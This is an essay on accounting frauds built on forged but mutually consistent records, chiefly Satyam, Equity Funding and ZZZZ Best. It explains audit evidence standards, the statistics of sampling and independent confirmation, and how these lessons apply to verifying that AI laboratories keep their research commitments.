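# Accounting frauds built on forged but consistent records, and what they suggest for checking AI labs

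## What auditors check, and why records that agree can all be false

On 30 September 2008, the balance sheet of Satyam Computer Services, an Indian software and outsourcing company, showed 5,361 crore rupees (a crore is ten million) in cash and bank balances. About 5,040 crore of that, roughly a billion US dollars at the time, did not exist. The chairman, B. Ramalinga Raju, admitted this on 7 January 2009 in an email to the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the country's stock market regulator. Many documents had supported the false figure. SEBI's *Order under Sections 11(1), 11(4) and 11B* summarises the charges against Satyam's auditors, which refer to monthly bank statements with extra entries, receipts for fixed deposits, letters confirming bank balances, and 7,561 fake sales invoices.

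Documents like these form a *record set*, meaning all the documents and data entries that describe the same fact. In this type of accounting fraud, a company invents an asset or a stream of sales and then fabricates the record set that a real one would have left. Satyam is one of five well-known examples. Equity Funding Corporation of America, which sold life insurance and mutual funds from Los Angeles, collapsed in 1973 with roughly 60,000 policies on its books that nobody had bought. ZZZZ Best, a Californian carpet cleaner, went bankrupt in 1987. More than four-fifths of its reported revenue came from contracts to restore damaged buildings, nearly all of them fictitious. The Italian dairy group Parmalat failed in December 2003 after claiming to hold about €3.95 billion in a Bank of America account that did not exist. Wirecard, a German payments company, conceded in June 2020 that €1.9 billion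 was probably fictitious and filed for insolvency within days. The money was supposedly in the Philippines in escrow accounts, where a trustee holds money for others under agreed conditions.

Anyone checking an AI laboratory that had agreed to limit its research would face the same difficulty, because most of the obvious evidence (usage logs, job schedules, purchase records) would come from the laboratory itself.

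### What an audit promises

In an audit, an outside accountant examines a company's financial statements and publishes an opinion on whether they present its position fairly. Management prepares the statements and is responsible for them, while the auditor is responsible for the opinion. *AS 1000*, the general standard of the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), requires the auditor to obtain "reasonable assurance" that the statements contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. A misstatement is material, roughly, if it is big enough to matter to someone relying on the accounts. Reasonable assurance is a high level of assurance short of certainty, which the standard does not express as a percentage.

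Fraud makes that level harder to reach. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), which many countries adopt. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025) contains the board's fraud standard. It warns that auditors are more likely to miss fraud than error, and that they are more likely to miss fraud by managers than by ordinary employees because managers can alter the records and override the controls. It also warns that collusion can make false evidence look persuasive.

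Auditors gather evidence in several ways, some of which a forger who controls the files can easily get past. *Inspection* means reading a contract or an invoice, or looking at a physical asset. *Recalculation* means redoing the arithmetic, which will be correct if the forger made the figures add up. Auditors also question staff, watch procedures such as a stock count, repeat some of the company's own checks, and compare figures that should move together, such as deposits and the interest on them. Satyam had figures to show for that last comparison, because its books recorded 376 crore of fictitious accrued interest alongside the fictitious deposits.

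In *external confirmation*, the auditor asks an outside party, such as a bank or a customer, about a balance or a contract and gets a written answer. The PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the US standard on audit evidence, treats this as a direct communication to the auditor. It does not accept questioning the company's own people as sufficient evidence by itself. It also cautions that people may work differently while an auditor is watching.

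### What is in the books, and what is missing from them

An *existence test* checks that something in the records is real. The auditor starts with a record and looks for the thing it describes. If a ledger has one line for a bank account holding 10 million, the auditor picks that line, finds the custodian (the party that holds the asset, here the bank) and asks whether the money is there.

Suppose the company has also borrowed 4 million from another bank and left the loan out of its ledger. Checking ledger entries won't reveal the loan, because it has no entry. A *completeness test* checks that everything real is in the records, so it has to start from another source. The auditor might ask every bank the company has dealt with for a full list of accounts and loans, or look through outgoing payments for anything that resembles interest, and then search the ledger for a match. Both methods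 fail if the auditor doesn't know about the lender and the payments went through someone else's account.

Satyam's accounts included invented cash, but Raju also admitted in his email that they understated a liability of 1,230 crore for funds he had arranged. Still, the main lie at all five companies was to record something that did not exist, so existence tests mattered most. A laboratory hiding forbidden research would instead want to leave chip-hours (one AI chip available or in use for one hour) out of its records, and a checker would have to find them without a log entry to start from.

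### What agreement is worth

Satyam's last reported quarter shows how easily false records can agree. By Raju's account, the company reported revenue of 2,700 crore when the true figure was 2,112, and an operating margin of 649 crore when the true figure was 61. Both were overstated by exactly 588 crore, and the company's fictitious cash and bank balances grew by the same amount over those three months. Making these numbers match took no skill. Double-entry bookkeeping records every amount in at least two accounts, so an invented cash sale raises revenue, profit and cash together, just as a real one would.

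To put this more exactly, what matters is how often the records would agree if they were honest, compared with how often they would agree if someone had forged them:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{records agree} \mid \text{honest})}{P(\text{records agree} \mid \text{forged})}$$

The odds of honesty after the comparison equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. If the ratio is 1, the comparison doesn't change the odds.

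Here are two cases with invented numbers. A checker thinks there is a 10% chance that a company has forged its cash balance, which is odds of 9 to 1 in favour of honesty. Honest ledgers and bank statements agree 98% of the time, and typing errors and payments in transit explain the rest.

Suppose first that one person controls both the ledger and the statement. A forger will copy the figures from one to the other and slip only occasionally, so the forged pair agrees 95% of the time, compared with 98% for an honest pair. The ratio is 0.98/0.95, or about 1.03. When the auditor finds that the two records agree, the chance of forgery falls only from 10% to 9.7%, so the auditor learns little from the check.

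If instead the bank writes the statement and gives it straight to the checker, a false ledger will agree with it only if someone at the bank helps the forger or the two match by chance. If the probability of this is 5%, the ratio becomes 0.98/0.05, or 19.6, and the chance of forgery falls to about 0.6%. Disagreement is also more informative. A mismatch with the bank's own statement would raise the chance of forgery to 84%, compared with 22% for a mismatch between two records by the same author.

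Collecting more documents from the same author does not fix this. Even if each extra match counted as independent evidence and multiplied the odds by about 1.03, ten matches would multiply them by only about 1.36, and it would take around 96 to equal one statement from the bank. Treating the matches as independent also overstates their weight, since a forger careful enough to match three documents will probably match the fourth. Under the PCAOB's evidence standard, too, more evidence of the same type "cannot compensate for the poor quality of that evidence".

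The number to worry about is the 0.05, because it assumes that the outside record really came from outside. Let $q$ be the chance that a forger would also control the supposed outsider, or the route by which the answer travels. The chance that forged records agree is then

$$0.95q + 0.05(1-q).$$

At $q = 0.1$ this comes to 0.14, and the likelihood ratio drops from 19.6 to 7. At $q = 0.5$ the ratio is below 2. So a modest doubt about who is answering removes most of the answer's value as evidence, and a forger who understands this will fake the answer as well as the ledger.

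### Why the route matters

Auditing standards rank evidence in much the same way, though without probabilities. Under the PCAOB's rules, evidence is generally more reliable if it comes from a knowledgeable source outside the company rather than from inside it, if the auditor obtains it directly, and if it is an original rather than a copy. These rules therefore rank a balance that the bank reports directly to the auditor above a bank statement that the client passes on.

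Who wrote a record and how it reached the auditor are separate questions. When a bank statement comes from the client's filing cabinet, the auditor has only the client's word that the bank wrote it, even though the bank's name is at the top. For an auditor worried about forgery, it may be little better evidence than the client's own ledger. This distinction was central to SEBI's case against Satyam's auditors, whom it accused of relying on bank confirmations that came through the company while ignoring others, received directly from banks, that showed the true balances. Price Waterhouse, the audit firm, denied any fraudulent practice.

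An amendment to US audit rules covers outside information that a company receives electronically and then gives to its auditor. According to the PCAOB (2025), it applies to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. The auditor must find out where the information came from and how the company handled it, and then either test whether the company changed it or test the company's controls over it. The second option looks weak against the frauds described here, since the people running the controls may be the forgers.

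### Whether auditors must detect forgery

When a forgery comes to light, the profession's usual defence is that auditors are not detectives and do not authenticate documents. The standards partly support this. In the US, an auditor "is not expected to be an expert in document authentication", but must do further work if something suggests that a document is false. The older international wording was even more lenient. Under the Australian version, issued by the Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (AUASB), an auditor with no reason to think otherwise "may accept records and documents as genuine".

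The IAASB has deleted that sentence from its fraud standard, for audits of periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. The IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2025), a staff paper explaining the revision, reports that respondents were sharply divided over the deletion. Accounting firms and professional bodies feared that readers would infer a new duty to establish authenticity. Regulators thought the change too timid and wanted the same idea removed from ISA 200, the standard on the auditor's overall objectives. Some respondents asked the board to state explicitly that auditors are not responsible for detecting fraud. The board declined, reasoning that auditors cannot give reasonable assurance that accounts are free of material misstatement from fraud without being responsible for detecting such misstatements, even if a properly run audit will sometimes miss one.

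The board kept part of the old defence. It declined to require a "suspicious mindset" because it wanted to keep an ordinary audit distinct from a forensic one, and it noted that powers to seize documents or interrogate people belong to investigators.

Auditors must still investigate if something leads them to believe that a document may not be authentic. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' text gives examples of such signs, including serial numbers out of sequence, an unexpected logo, or a file last edited after its supposed completion, but it does not require any procedure designed to look for them. This rule is poorly suited to catching a skilled forger, because the duty begins with a visible flaw, so a better forgery is less likely to trigger an investigation.

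Auditors face pressure from outside the firms to do more about fraud. *The Auditor’s Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, a statement from the SEC, the US securities regulator, describes auditors as gatekeepers with a responsibility to consider fraud. The Public Interest Oversight Board (PIOB 2026), which supervises the IAASB, points to major scandals in which auditors failed to deal properly with falsified documents, and supports removing the "genuine" sentence from ISA 200 as well. But when the US board rewrote its general standard, Grant Thornton, a large audit firm, worried that new wording could widen the "expectations gap" between the assurance investors think they are getting and the assurance an audit can give.

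The IAASB (2026) opened a consultation on new evidence standards in August. According to the AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), the drafts would require auditors to evaluate the reliability of information, not just consider it, as they must now. Authenticity is one attribute auditors might weigh, but they would not have to consider it for every document. The drafts would also delete the sentence in ISA 200. The IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) aims for final standards in the last quarter of 2027, and the proposal allows about eighteen months after approval, which suggests they would take effect around the middle of 2029.

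The firms have a reasonable case about skill and cost. Few accountants could spot a well-forged letterhead, and paying specialists to examine every invoice would make audits far more expensive. But auditors can get strong evidence without being able to spot forgeries. An auditor who gets the balance from the bank, through a channel the client can't interfere with, has little need to judge the client's copy. The defence that an auditor is "not a detective" therefore excuses missing a forged signature better than it excuses never asking the bank.

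Getting an answer that the forger does not control takes several steps, and each of the five companies got past auditors at a different one:

1. Choose which files to examine, and see them before anyone can produce them to order (Equity Funding).
2. Visit the site, and find out who the counterparty, the other side of the recorded transaction, really is (ZZZZ Best).
3. Send the confirmation request yourself (Parmalat).
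4. Trace each document to the source that supposedly issued it (Satyam).
5. Ask the bank that holds the money, rather than the trustee (Wirecard).

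## Drawing a sample when files can be forged overnight (Equity Funding)

Equity Funding sold mutual fund shares and life insurance as a package. A customer bought shares in a mutual fund (a pooled fund of investments), borrowed against them, and used the loan to pay the insurance premium. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants' *Report of the Special Committee on Equity Funding* (1975) gives the example of a customer who buys $1,000 of shares and borrows $400 against them to pay the first year's premium. The customer took out another loan for each year's premium, and after ten years sold enough shares to repay the loans. If the fund had done well, the remaining shares might be worth as much as the customer had paid in, which would make the insurance free.

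One subsidiary sold the package and kept the loan records. Another, Equity Funding Life Insurance Company, issued most of the policies after 1967. In a policy's first year, the seller owed the insurer the premium and the insurer owed the seller a commission of about the same amount, so the debts cancelled and no cash moved between the companies. In later years the companies settled in lump sums through the parent. This arrangement was legitimate, but it meant an auditor with only the insurer's books could not trace any one customer's premium to a bank deposit.

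### From invented loans to invented policies

The fraud began with the loans in about 1964. Staff wrote ledger entries that increased what customers supposedly owed and raised the company's commission income by the same amount. They barely tried to produce paperwork for these entries. According to the AICPA, $61 million of the loans, or 61% of the total, were fictitious by the end of 1972.

Two published prospectuses already contradicted each other. Equity Funding claimed to have sold $226.3 million of life insurance in 1966, most of it in policies of the Pennsylvania Life Insurance Company. Pennsylvania Life put Equity Funding's sales of its policies at $58.6 million. No auditor or regulator seems to have noticed the discrepancy until the financial weekly *Barron's* pointed it out in April 1973 (Robertson 1973, *Those daring young con men of equity funding*, in *Fortune*).

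The AICPA dates the start of the second stage to 1969, and Robertson dates it to 1970. Life insurers often pass policies to a reinsurer, which pays cash up front, takes on the risk and receives most of the later premiums. Equity Funding Life got unusually good terms, about 180% of the first year's premium, because it guaranteed that 85% of the business would renew in the second year. When real sales were poor in 1970, its staff began inventing policies and selling them to the reinsurers too. The parent company reported a 9% rise in profits that year. Without the insurer's contribution, reported profits would have fallen by 24%.

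An invented policy brought in money in its first year and cost the insurer money every year after that. For a policy with a $100 premium, the reinsurer paid $180 minus the first year's premium, which left the insurer with $80 in cash. In the second year the insurer owed the reinsurer 90% of the renewal premium, or $90, but no customer had paid that premium. To raise the $90, the insurer had to invent 1.125 new policies, and the following year it owed premiums on all 2.125.

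More generally, let $I_t$ be the yearly premiums on all invented policies in year $t$, and let $s$ be the share of the previous year's policies that the insurer reports as renewed. If new inventions have to cover all the payments, then

$$I_t = sI_{t-1} + \frac{0.9}{0.8}\,sI_{t-1} = 2.125\,s\,I_{t-1}.$$

With $s$ at 0.85, the total grows by a factor of about 1.8 each year. Reporting more cancellations would have slowed the growth, but to stop it the insurer would have had to report losing more than half its customers every year. The insurer had also guaranteed to make up any second-year shortfall below 85%.

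An accountant who did a fuller calculation for *Fortune* estimated that $1 million of invented premiums in the first year would lead to more than $7 billion of invented insurance by the tenth. The actual growth was a little slower than the formula implies, perhaps because the company also had real income and borrowed money. The amount payable on death under the invented policies grew by a factor of 1.6, from about $1.3 billion at the end of 1971 to $2.1 billion a year later.

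### What staff forged, and when

Equity Funding's staff made the main false entries by hand, then used the computer for the supporting detail, which saved them an enormous amount of clerical work. In 1972, for example, they used it to rebuild the insurer's journals, policy files and general ledger for the whole year, so that the invented business appeared to arrive steadily and not all in one month. The AICPA committee, which interviewed the bankruptcy trustee's staff and some of the company's employees, preferred the term "computer-assisted fraud". Popular accounts instead treat the case as a computer crime. Kalat, in *Nervous System*, a column on the history of cybersecurity, describes one program that generated false policies faster than any human could and another that hid them from auditors, and concludes that no auditor could have found the fraud without a programming expert.

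The people running the scheme still had to tell the false policies from the real ones. According to Robertson, they filed the invented business in the computer under Department 99 and explained its rapid growth as mail-order sales. The company never billed anyone for it, and some data-processing employees wondered why. The chief actuary also had his own small computer, separate from the main system, which he apparently used to keep senior managers informed of the company's true position.

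The forgery within the insurer's books was thorough. Staff adjusted commissions, medical fees and the cost of credit reports to suit the invented premiums, and they recorded a plausible number of cancellations and deaths. The insurer even paid state tax on the invented premiums. But the invented loans and the invented policies were separate schemes, and staff never matched them to each other. A real sale would have left corresponding entries in the books of both subsidiaries. Many of the false sales did not, so an auditor who compared the two sets of books had a good chance of finding the mismatch.

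A real policy had a file containing an application, a medical report and a copy of the policy. The AICPA committee concluded that staff apparently prepared such documents for the false entries only when auditors asked for them. They either forged what the auditor had requested or handed over papers from a real policy that the customer had cancelled. Later the company opened an office a couple of miles from its headquarters, where a few young women made up applications and health records. They seem not to have understood what the records were for. The company planned to have a file for every invented policy, but the work was far from finished when the fraud came out.

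Fred Levin, the insurer's president, forbade auditors to write to policyholders, saying it would "upset the salesmen". Auditors did not usually write to policyholders anyway.

The loans were harder to fake, because the auditors did write to borrowers. The company had about 20,000 real customer programmes and claimed 50,000. For the 1972 audit, staff printed the real ones repeatedly until they reached the total they needed, leaving off the borrowers' names and the first two digits of each five-digit number. Only a thousand three-digit endings are possible, so repeated numbers looked normal. The auditors, Seidman & Seidman, chose 2,000 entries to confirm. Someone used the computer to find the entries that repeated a loan already in the sample, and gave the auditors other names and addresses for them. Some belonged to friends who would confirm the loans.

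The insurer also claimed to hold $24 million of bonds at American National Bank and Trust in Chicago. To support this, staff rented an office in the city under the name "American National Trust" and posted letters to it addressed to "American National Bank" until the post office got used to delivering them there. They then prepared the auditors' confirmation request, addressed it to the rented office and gave it to the auditors to mail. An Equity Funding officer flew to Chicago to intercept it. When nothing arrived for several days, the conspirators feared that the real bank had received it, but the auditors had forgotten to post it. When it came, the officer apparently signed it and sent it back. Staff also counterfeited some bonds but apparently never used them, possibly because they were so badly made.

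### What a sample would have found

If a fraction $p$ of the files are false and an auditor picks $n$ at random from a large number, the chance that every one is real is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

The AICPA's figures, which draw on the trustee's work, give the total value of the false policies, not how many there were, so $p$ is only approximate. If real and false policies were about the same size, $p$ was 0.59 at the end of 1971 and 0.66 a year later. At the 1972 figure, a sample of five policies would have had about a 1 in 200 chance of containing only real ones, and a sample of ten about a 1 in 43,000 chance.

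So any sensible sample of the insurer's policies must have included false ones, and in at least one sample the problems were visible. Ranger National Life, a reinsurer, sent an accountant from the firm Peat, Marwick, Mitchell to check the business it was buying. On his second visit, early in 1971, he had questions about more than 20% of the policies in his sample, and some of their files were missing. Since Levin would not let anyone write to policyholders, the firm sent 66 letters to the salesmen and got 49 confirmations. One participant in the fraud thought head office had told the branches to confirm the policies and send the letters back. When a few answers came back negative, officials planned to pose as salesmen over a speakerphone, though it is unclear whether they did. On a third visit the insurer's staff said they were too busy to help, and the accountants left and never returned.

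The sample had worked, then, and the company survived by controlling what happened between the choice of a file and its arrival. Suppose staff can forge a share $f$ of the false files convincingly before they hand them over. The chance that the auditor sees nothing wrong becomes

$$\bigl(1-p(1-f)\bigr)^n.$$

With 20 files and $p$ at 0.66, the chance of missing the fraud is practically zero if the auditor takes the files at once and staff have no time to forge any. If they have time to forge 90% of the false ones, it is about 26%, and at 99% it is 88%. A larger sample is more likely to include a false file that staff haven't forged, and it also gives them more to forge in the same time. The AICPA committee did not record how long auditors waited for their files, but forging a file on request always required some delay, because staff first had to learn which file the auditor wanted.

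Taking files quickly would not have worked if the company had already forged all of them, but forging them all on paper would have been slow. At 50 files a day (a rate assumed for illustration), forging files for roughly 60,000 invented policies would have taken nearly five years of working days, while the number of policies kept growing. With digital records, a forger could have the whole archive ready in advance, so taking files quickly would help much less.

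The padded loan list needed a different test, because each line referred to a real loan and would pass if checked alone. A sample could expose the padding only by including the same loan twice. If each of the 20,000 loans appeared two or three times among 50,000 lines, a sample of 50 lines had about a 4% chance of containing a repeat, while a sample of 2,000 would contain about 64 repeated pairs. Seidman & Seidman's sample was therefore large enough to uncover the padding, which is why somebody had to get hold of the sample. An auditor with the full loan numbers could have sorted the list and found the repeats without sampling.

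### The last thirty days

Ronald Secrist, who had been an officer at two of the group's insurers, lost his job in February 1973. According to the Supreme Court's *Dirks v. SEC* (1983), on 6 March he told Ray Dirks, a New York analyst of insurance stocks, that Equity Funding had vastly overstated its assets and that regulators had failed to act when other employees made similar charges. On 7 March Secrist spoke to the New York State Insurance Department.

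A version of his story reached the SEC's Los Angeles office on 9 March through California's insurance department. *Statement of the Honorable Ray Garrett, Jr* (Garrett, 1973), the SEC chairman's testimony to a Senate subcommittee, includes the resulting memo as an attachment. The memo's author suggested that if the informant could not supply details, any inspection should wait until the following year, when more staff would be available.

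The Illinois insurance department moved faster. Its examiners arrived on 12 March without notice, pretending to be there for a routine audit, and a Californian examiner joined them on 16 March. Levin had once worked for the Illinois department and knew that it normally gave notice, so the pretence did not fool him for long.

Dirks, meanwhile, was in Los Angeles looking into the charges and telling people what he had heard. He urged William Blundell, the *Wall Street Journal*'s bureau chief there, to write about them. According to the Supreme Court, Blundell declined because he did not believe so large a fraud could have gone undetected and he feared a libel suit. Five investment advisers took Dirks more seriously and sold more than $16 million of Equity Funding securities. In two weeks the share price fell from $26 to less than $15. Other investors had not heard the charges. On 21 March,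 one adviser got Princeton University's permission to buy the stock, and it bought 66,000 shares the next day, according to an SEC administrative law judge's decision (Markun 1978, *In the Matter of The Boston Company Institutional Investors, Inc*).

Blundell called the SEC on Friday 23 March. Over that weekend some of the insurer's employees tried to mix the invented policies in with the real ones, to make them harder to count. On 27 March the SEC questioned Dirks and two former employees. The same day, the New York Stock Exchange halted trading in the shares, and the SEC ordered its own trading suspension from the next morning. SEC staff still did not know whether there was a massive fraud or a campaign of false rumours meant to drive the price down, but they thought either one justified a halt.

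The SEC had asked the company's executives to deny the rumours in sworn statements. On 29 March the lawyer for Stanley Goldblum, the chairman, said his client would not sign one. The same day, three employees told the auditors what they knew. By the next morning the SEC had also heard from First National City Bank, the company's main lender, whose officers had been talking to a senior Equity Funding official. This gave the SEC its first confirmation of the fraud from high up in the company.

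By 30 March the state examiners had been in the company's offices for up to eighteen days and had not found any false policies. That day the Illinois examiners visited American National Bank and Trust in Chicago and learned that $24.6 million of the insurer's bonds had never been there. California seized the insurer that evening. Larry Baker, the state official who led the seizure, later described the evidence at that point as "nothing but stories."

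Goldblum, Levin and the chief financial officer resigned at a board meeting on 1 April. At the same meeting, the auditors said they had phoned people listed as policyholders in some suspicious blocks of business. Of the 35 they reached, only six said they had the policy in question. The SEC sued the company on 2 April, and Equity Funding filed for bankruptcy on 5 April, about nine years after the first false entries.

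Secrist was the breaking source, meaning the person or record outside the forgers' control that made the fraud untenable. The wave of selling, the unannounced audit and the bank check all trace back to him. The audit put pressure on the company but did not find a false policy. The bank check produced the first hard evidence, but only after trading had stopped and the chairman had refused to deny the charges under oath.

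One objection is that earlier tips had achieved nothing. In late 1971 a local attorney told the SEC that the company might have misstated its assets. SEC staff questioned present and former officials, who denied any wrongdoing, and then dropped the matter. The SEC later concluded that at least one of those witnesses had withheld what he knew and had apparently tried to extort money from the company for his silence. Dirks's side told the Supreme Court at oral argument that some of Secrist's allegations had also proved false. In 1973, unlike in 1971, Dirks took the story to shareholders, who could act on it without proof, and other former employees were willing to talk. Secrist's disclosure was decisive, but it might also have failed if he had told only the regulators.

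The bank's answer still took far less work to get than any other proof anyone obtained. It required a single visit, which the examiners could presumably have made on their second day.

### Would an ordinary audit have found it?

The AICPA committee thought that customary procedures, properly applied, would have given reasonable assurance of detecting the fraud, and that auditors needed no special computer skills to carry them out. For the loans, these procedures included printing the list under the auditor's control, with names and full account numbers, and reconciling the total to the ledger.

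The accountants' professional body had an obvious interest in concluding that its standards were sound and that any failure lay in how auditors applied them. The committee did not investigate what the auditors had done. Two of its five members objected to publishing during the litigation, partly because readers might infer that the audits had been deficient.

The auditors argued that the company's officers had deceived them too. A jury rejected this defence and convicted three men who had audited the parent company of fraud. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld their convictions in *United States of America v. Julian S. H. Weiner* (1978). The trial judge thought that the men had been victims at first, but that they must eventually have realised what was going on and had then helped it along.

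The court's account of the 1970 audit gives the AICPA committee's view some support, because a very ordinary audit procedure exposed a discrepancy. A junior auditor, Frank West, added up a few pages of the loan list, multiplied by the number of pages and found that the result fell far short of the stated total. Company staff had added an extra $10 million to that total. An Equity Funding manager then made up a reconciliation and gave it to West's supervisor, Solomon Block, who asked no more questions about the discrepancy. The company had offered Block a trip to Rome in return for his cooperation. Block had also told the company that some of its confirmations arrived in envelopes with unlikely postmarks.

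The AICPA committee was probably right about the loans, and "we were deceived" is a poor excuse for auditors whose own check had found the problem. The policies are a harder case. Nobody accused Haskins & Sells, which audited the insurer until 1971, of joining in the fraud. Robertson reports that the firm took the steady premium income from the parent as the best proof that the policyholders existed, although that income may have been only entries on the group's own ledgers. Tracing the premiums properly would have meant working through the books of both subsidiaries. The most direct test was to ask policyholders, but the committee conceded that auditors had not generally thought this necessary. It recommended that the profession consider clarifying its guidance.

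### Choosing a sample and taking possession of it

The following procedure is aimed at the particular tricks that worked at Equity Funding.

1. Get the complete list before choosing anything. It should show every name and full account number, and the checker should run it off personally or watch someone do it. Add it up, compare the total with the ledger, and sort it to look for repeats.

2. Keep a copy of the list where the company can't reach it, and take another copy at a later date without warning. Equity Funding Life rebuilt a whole year of records in 1972, and an earlier copy would have shown the changes.

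3. Decide how small a fraud would still matter, and set the sample size from that. For a 95% chance of picking at least one false file, $n$ must be at least $\ln(0.05)/\ln(1-p)$. Three files are enough if two-thirds are false. It takes 59 if 5% are false, and 299 if 1% are.

4. Pick the files at random, away from the company's staff and computers, and tell nobody which ones they are until the moment of collection.

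5. Go to the file room with the clerk and take the originals straight away. If there are too many to collect at once, ask for them in small batches, and name each batch only on arrival.

6. Write down which files are missing before leaving the room. If one turns up the next day, record it as late and find out where it was. A late file should count as a failure until someone outside the company has confirmed what is in it.

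7. Hold on to the selection afterwards. Seidman & Seidman's 2,000 names were useful to the forgers because they got the list while they could still change the addresses.

8. Contact some of the people named in the files, using contact details from outside the company. If the company forbids this, as Levin did, treat the refusal as a finding and don't settle for asking its salesmen.

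## Visiting the site and finding out who the counterparty is (ZZZZ Best)

Contacting the people named in a file only helps if they are independent of the company. ZZZZ Best's first auditor asked the company's main customer whether the contracts were real, but an accomplice ran that customer and confirmed them. When a second audit firm insisted on seeing a building, ZZZZ Best found one and put up signs there.

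In 1982, while still at school, Barry Minkow started ZZZZ Best, a carpet-cleaning company, in his parents' garage in the Los Angeles suburb of Reseda. The carpet cleaning was real, and by 1987 the company had 21 offices and about 1,000 employees. But it made little or no profit, and banks would not lend to a teenager. In 1985 Minkow and his associates invented a second business, which supposedly repaired office buildings after fires and floods and was paid by insurers.

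This business soon became much larger than the first. A company filing put restoration at 89% of the $33.3 million revenue for the nine months to January 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times article *ZZZZ Best Internal Probe Turns Up ‘Questions’ on Financial Statements*. Minkow later admitted that 90% of the restoration jobs had never existed, the same paper reported in *Minkow Is Convicted on All Charges*. Before he admitted this, the company had sold $13.2 million of stock and warrants to the public, and its share price had risen from $4 to more than $18.

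### One contract on paper

The paperwork for one of these jobs, in San Diego, is in an appendix to an article by Edward Labaton, a lawyer for the investors who sued (Labaton, *The Gatekeepers Are Still Accountable Even After Central Bank*). On 2 December 1986, a firm called Interstate Appraisal Services, which claimed to act for large insurers, wrote to Minkow accepting his bid for contract number 0147. The contract was a single printed sheet, about as detailed as the form ZZZZ Best used for $100 household jobs. It called for 610,000 square feet of new carpet and the cleaning of another 172,000 for about $8.26 million.

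The arithmetic was correct. Removing 610,000 square feet of carpet at $2.85 a square foot comes to $1,738,500, as the sheet states, and the three instalments in Interstate's letter add up to the contract price less about $2,500, apparently the insurance deductible. But the sheet names only an insurer's agent, not the insurer, and the phone number next to the agent's San Diego address appears to be Interstate's own number in Van Nuys, near Los Angeles.

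Real restoration work would also have produced records of costs. ZZZZ Best could show payments to Marbil Marketing, another shell company controlled by Minkow's accomplices. Mark Morze, who ran the restoration business, forged much of the paperwork and later said he had needed only an Apple computer, correction fluid and a photocopier. According to the Los Angeles Times' *3 ZZZZ Best Officers Enter Guilty Pleas*, a tool distributor on the company's board helped produce records of large deliveries he never made, and the chief operations officer signed false invoices.

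The customers seemed to pay their bills too. When a payment fell due, Minkow wrote the cheque himself on an account in the "customer's" name (Flesher, 2022, *ZZZZ Best Founder Is Indicted on Federal Fraud Charges*). Since accomplices ran both the supplier and the customer, the same money could leave ZZZZ Best as a cost and come back as revenue. Genuine bank statements would show both payments.

Moving money in a circle cannot produce a profit, though. If a job has reported revenue $R$ and profit margin $m$, the company pays out $(1-m)R$ in costs. Even if all of that comes back, $mR$ is still missing. Labaton says ZZZZ Best claimed margins of 30% to 40%. On the San Diego contract, that means $2.5 million to $3.3 million would have had to come from elsewhere, such as a new loan or a share sale, or remain on the books as an unpaid bill. An auditor could have looked for this gap by asking where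 Interstate got its money, which on a real job would have come from an insurance company.

### Greenspan's six sources

George Greenspan, an accountant who worked alone, audited ZZZZ Best for the year ending in April 1986. The textbook *Auditing Cases* describes his work in its chapter *ZZZZ Best Company, Inc*. He compared the company's financial ratios with those of its industry, read the main documents for the restoration jobs, and confirmed the contracts with Tom Padgett, the head of Interstate.

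Padgett was an insurance claims adjuster who lifted weights with Minkow. At first Minkow paid him $100 a week to tell banks over the phone that ZZZZ Best had occasional restoration work, supposedly to save on red tape. By the time of Greenspan's audit he was a willing partner in the fraud.

Greenspan later defended his audit before a subcommittee of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, which published its hearings as *Failure of ZZZZ Best Co* (1988). He said that "at least six different sources, including payment for the job" had satisfied him that the jobs existed. But the documents, the payments and Padgett's confirmation all came from Minkow's group, so confirmation from one honest outsider would have been better evidence. Payment is usually good evidence of a sale, but here it showed only that someone had put money in Interstate's account.

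So Greenspan could match the contract to the invoice, the invoice to the payment and the payment to Padgett's confirmation without checking whether anyone had repaired a building. He visited none of the sites. "Sometimes you do; sometimes you don't", he told the subcommittee. The AICPA investigated him at length and ruled in 1998 that there was no prima facie evidence he had broken its code of conduct. Two state boards reached similar conclusions. He may well have done what his profession expected, but he approved accounts in which nearly half the revenue was fictitious.

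### The tour of Sacramento

In September 1986 ZZZZ Best replaced Greenspan with Ernst & Whinney, one of the eight largest accounting firms, apparently because its investment bank wanted a better-known name. The firm's first job was to review a single quarter's figures, a much more limited check than an audit. It quoted at most $7,500 for this review and $29,000 for the full-year audit that would follow. According to *Auditing Cases*, Minkow's group spent millions of dollars staging sites for these auditors.

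According to Labaton, the firm already had plenty of reasons for doubt. The contracts gave no addresses, and Minkow said the addresses and the insurers' names were secret. Interstate was the only other party to any of the contracts. The auditors' file contained a credit report showing that Padgett had formed Interstate in 1985 and that its credit rating was $50.

Larry Gray, the partner in charge, wanted to see the Sacramento job. Minkow would not tell him where it was, so on 27 October Gray went to look for it himself and picked out a likely building from the construction activity. Minkow then sent two men to Sacramento to find a large building with work under way, and they chose the same one. *Auditing Cases* puts this down to chance, but both sides were looking for the same thing, and there can't have been many candidates. Gray must have found the match reassuring, but for the same reason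 it was weak evidence that the job was real.

The two men posed as leasing agents. They told the construction supervisor that a large tenant wanted to look around at the weekend, and he gave them the keys. They put up signs naming ZZZZ Best as the contractor, and paid the security officer to greet the visitors as if he had been expecting them. The building had never been damaged; builders were still finishing it. The tour took place on Sunday 23 November, nearly four weeks after Gray's own trip, and Labaton says nobody else was in the building.

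Morze led the tour, and a lawyer from the firm representing ZZZZ Best came along. They first stopped at the office of Assured Property Management, where they met Mark Roddy, who was supposedly overseeing the repairs for the insurer. Minkow had set up both Assured and Interstate to generate fake contracts, but Gray had a letter describing them as unaffiliated.

According to Gray's memo of the visit, he was told that a water tank on the roof had emptied, wrecking parts of the top floors and flooding the building down to about the fifth floor. He saw parts of three floors, where Morze pointed out carpet and paint as ZZZZ Best's work. Some areas were plainly unfinished, and Morze said the tenants were doing those themselves. Gray concluded that the tour had been useful for understanding the extent of the damage.

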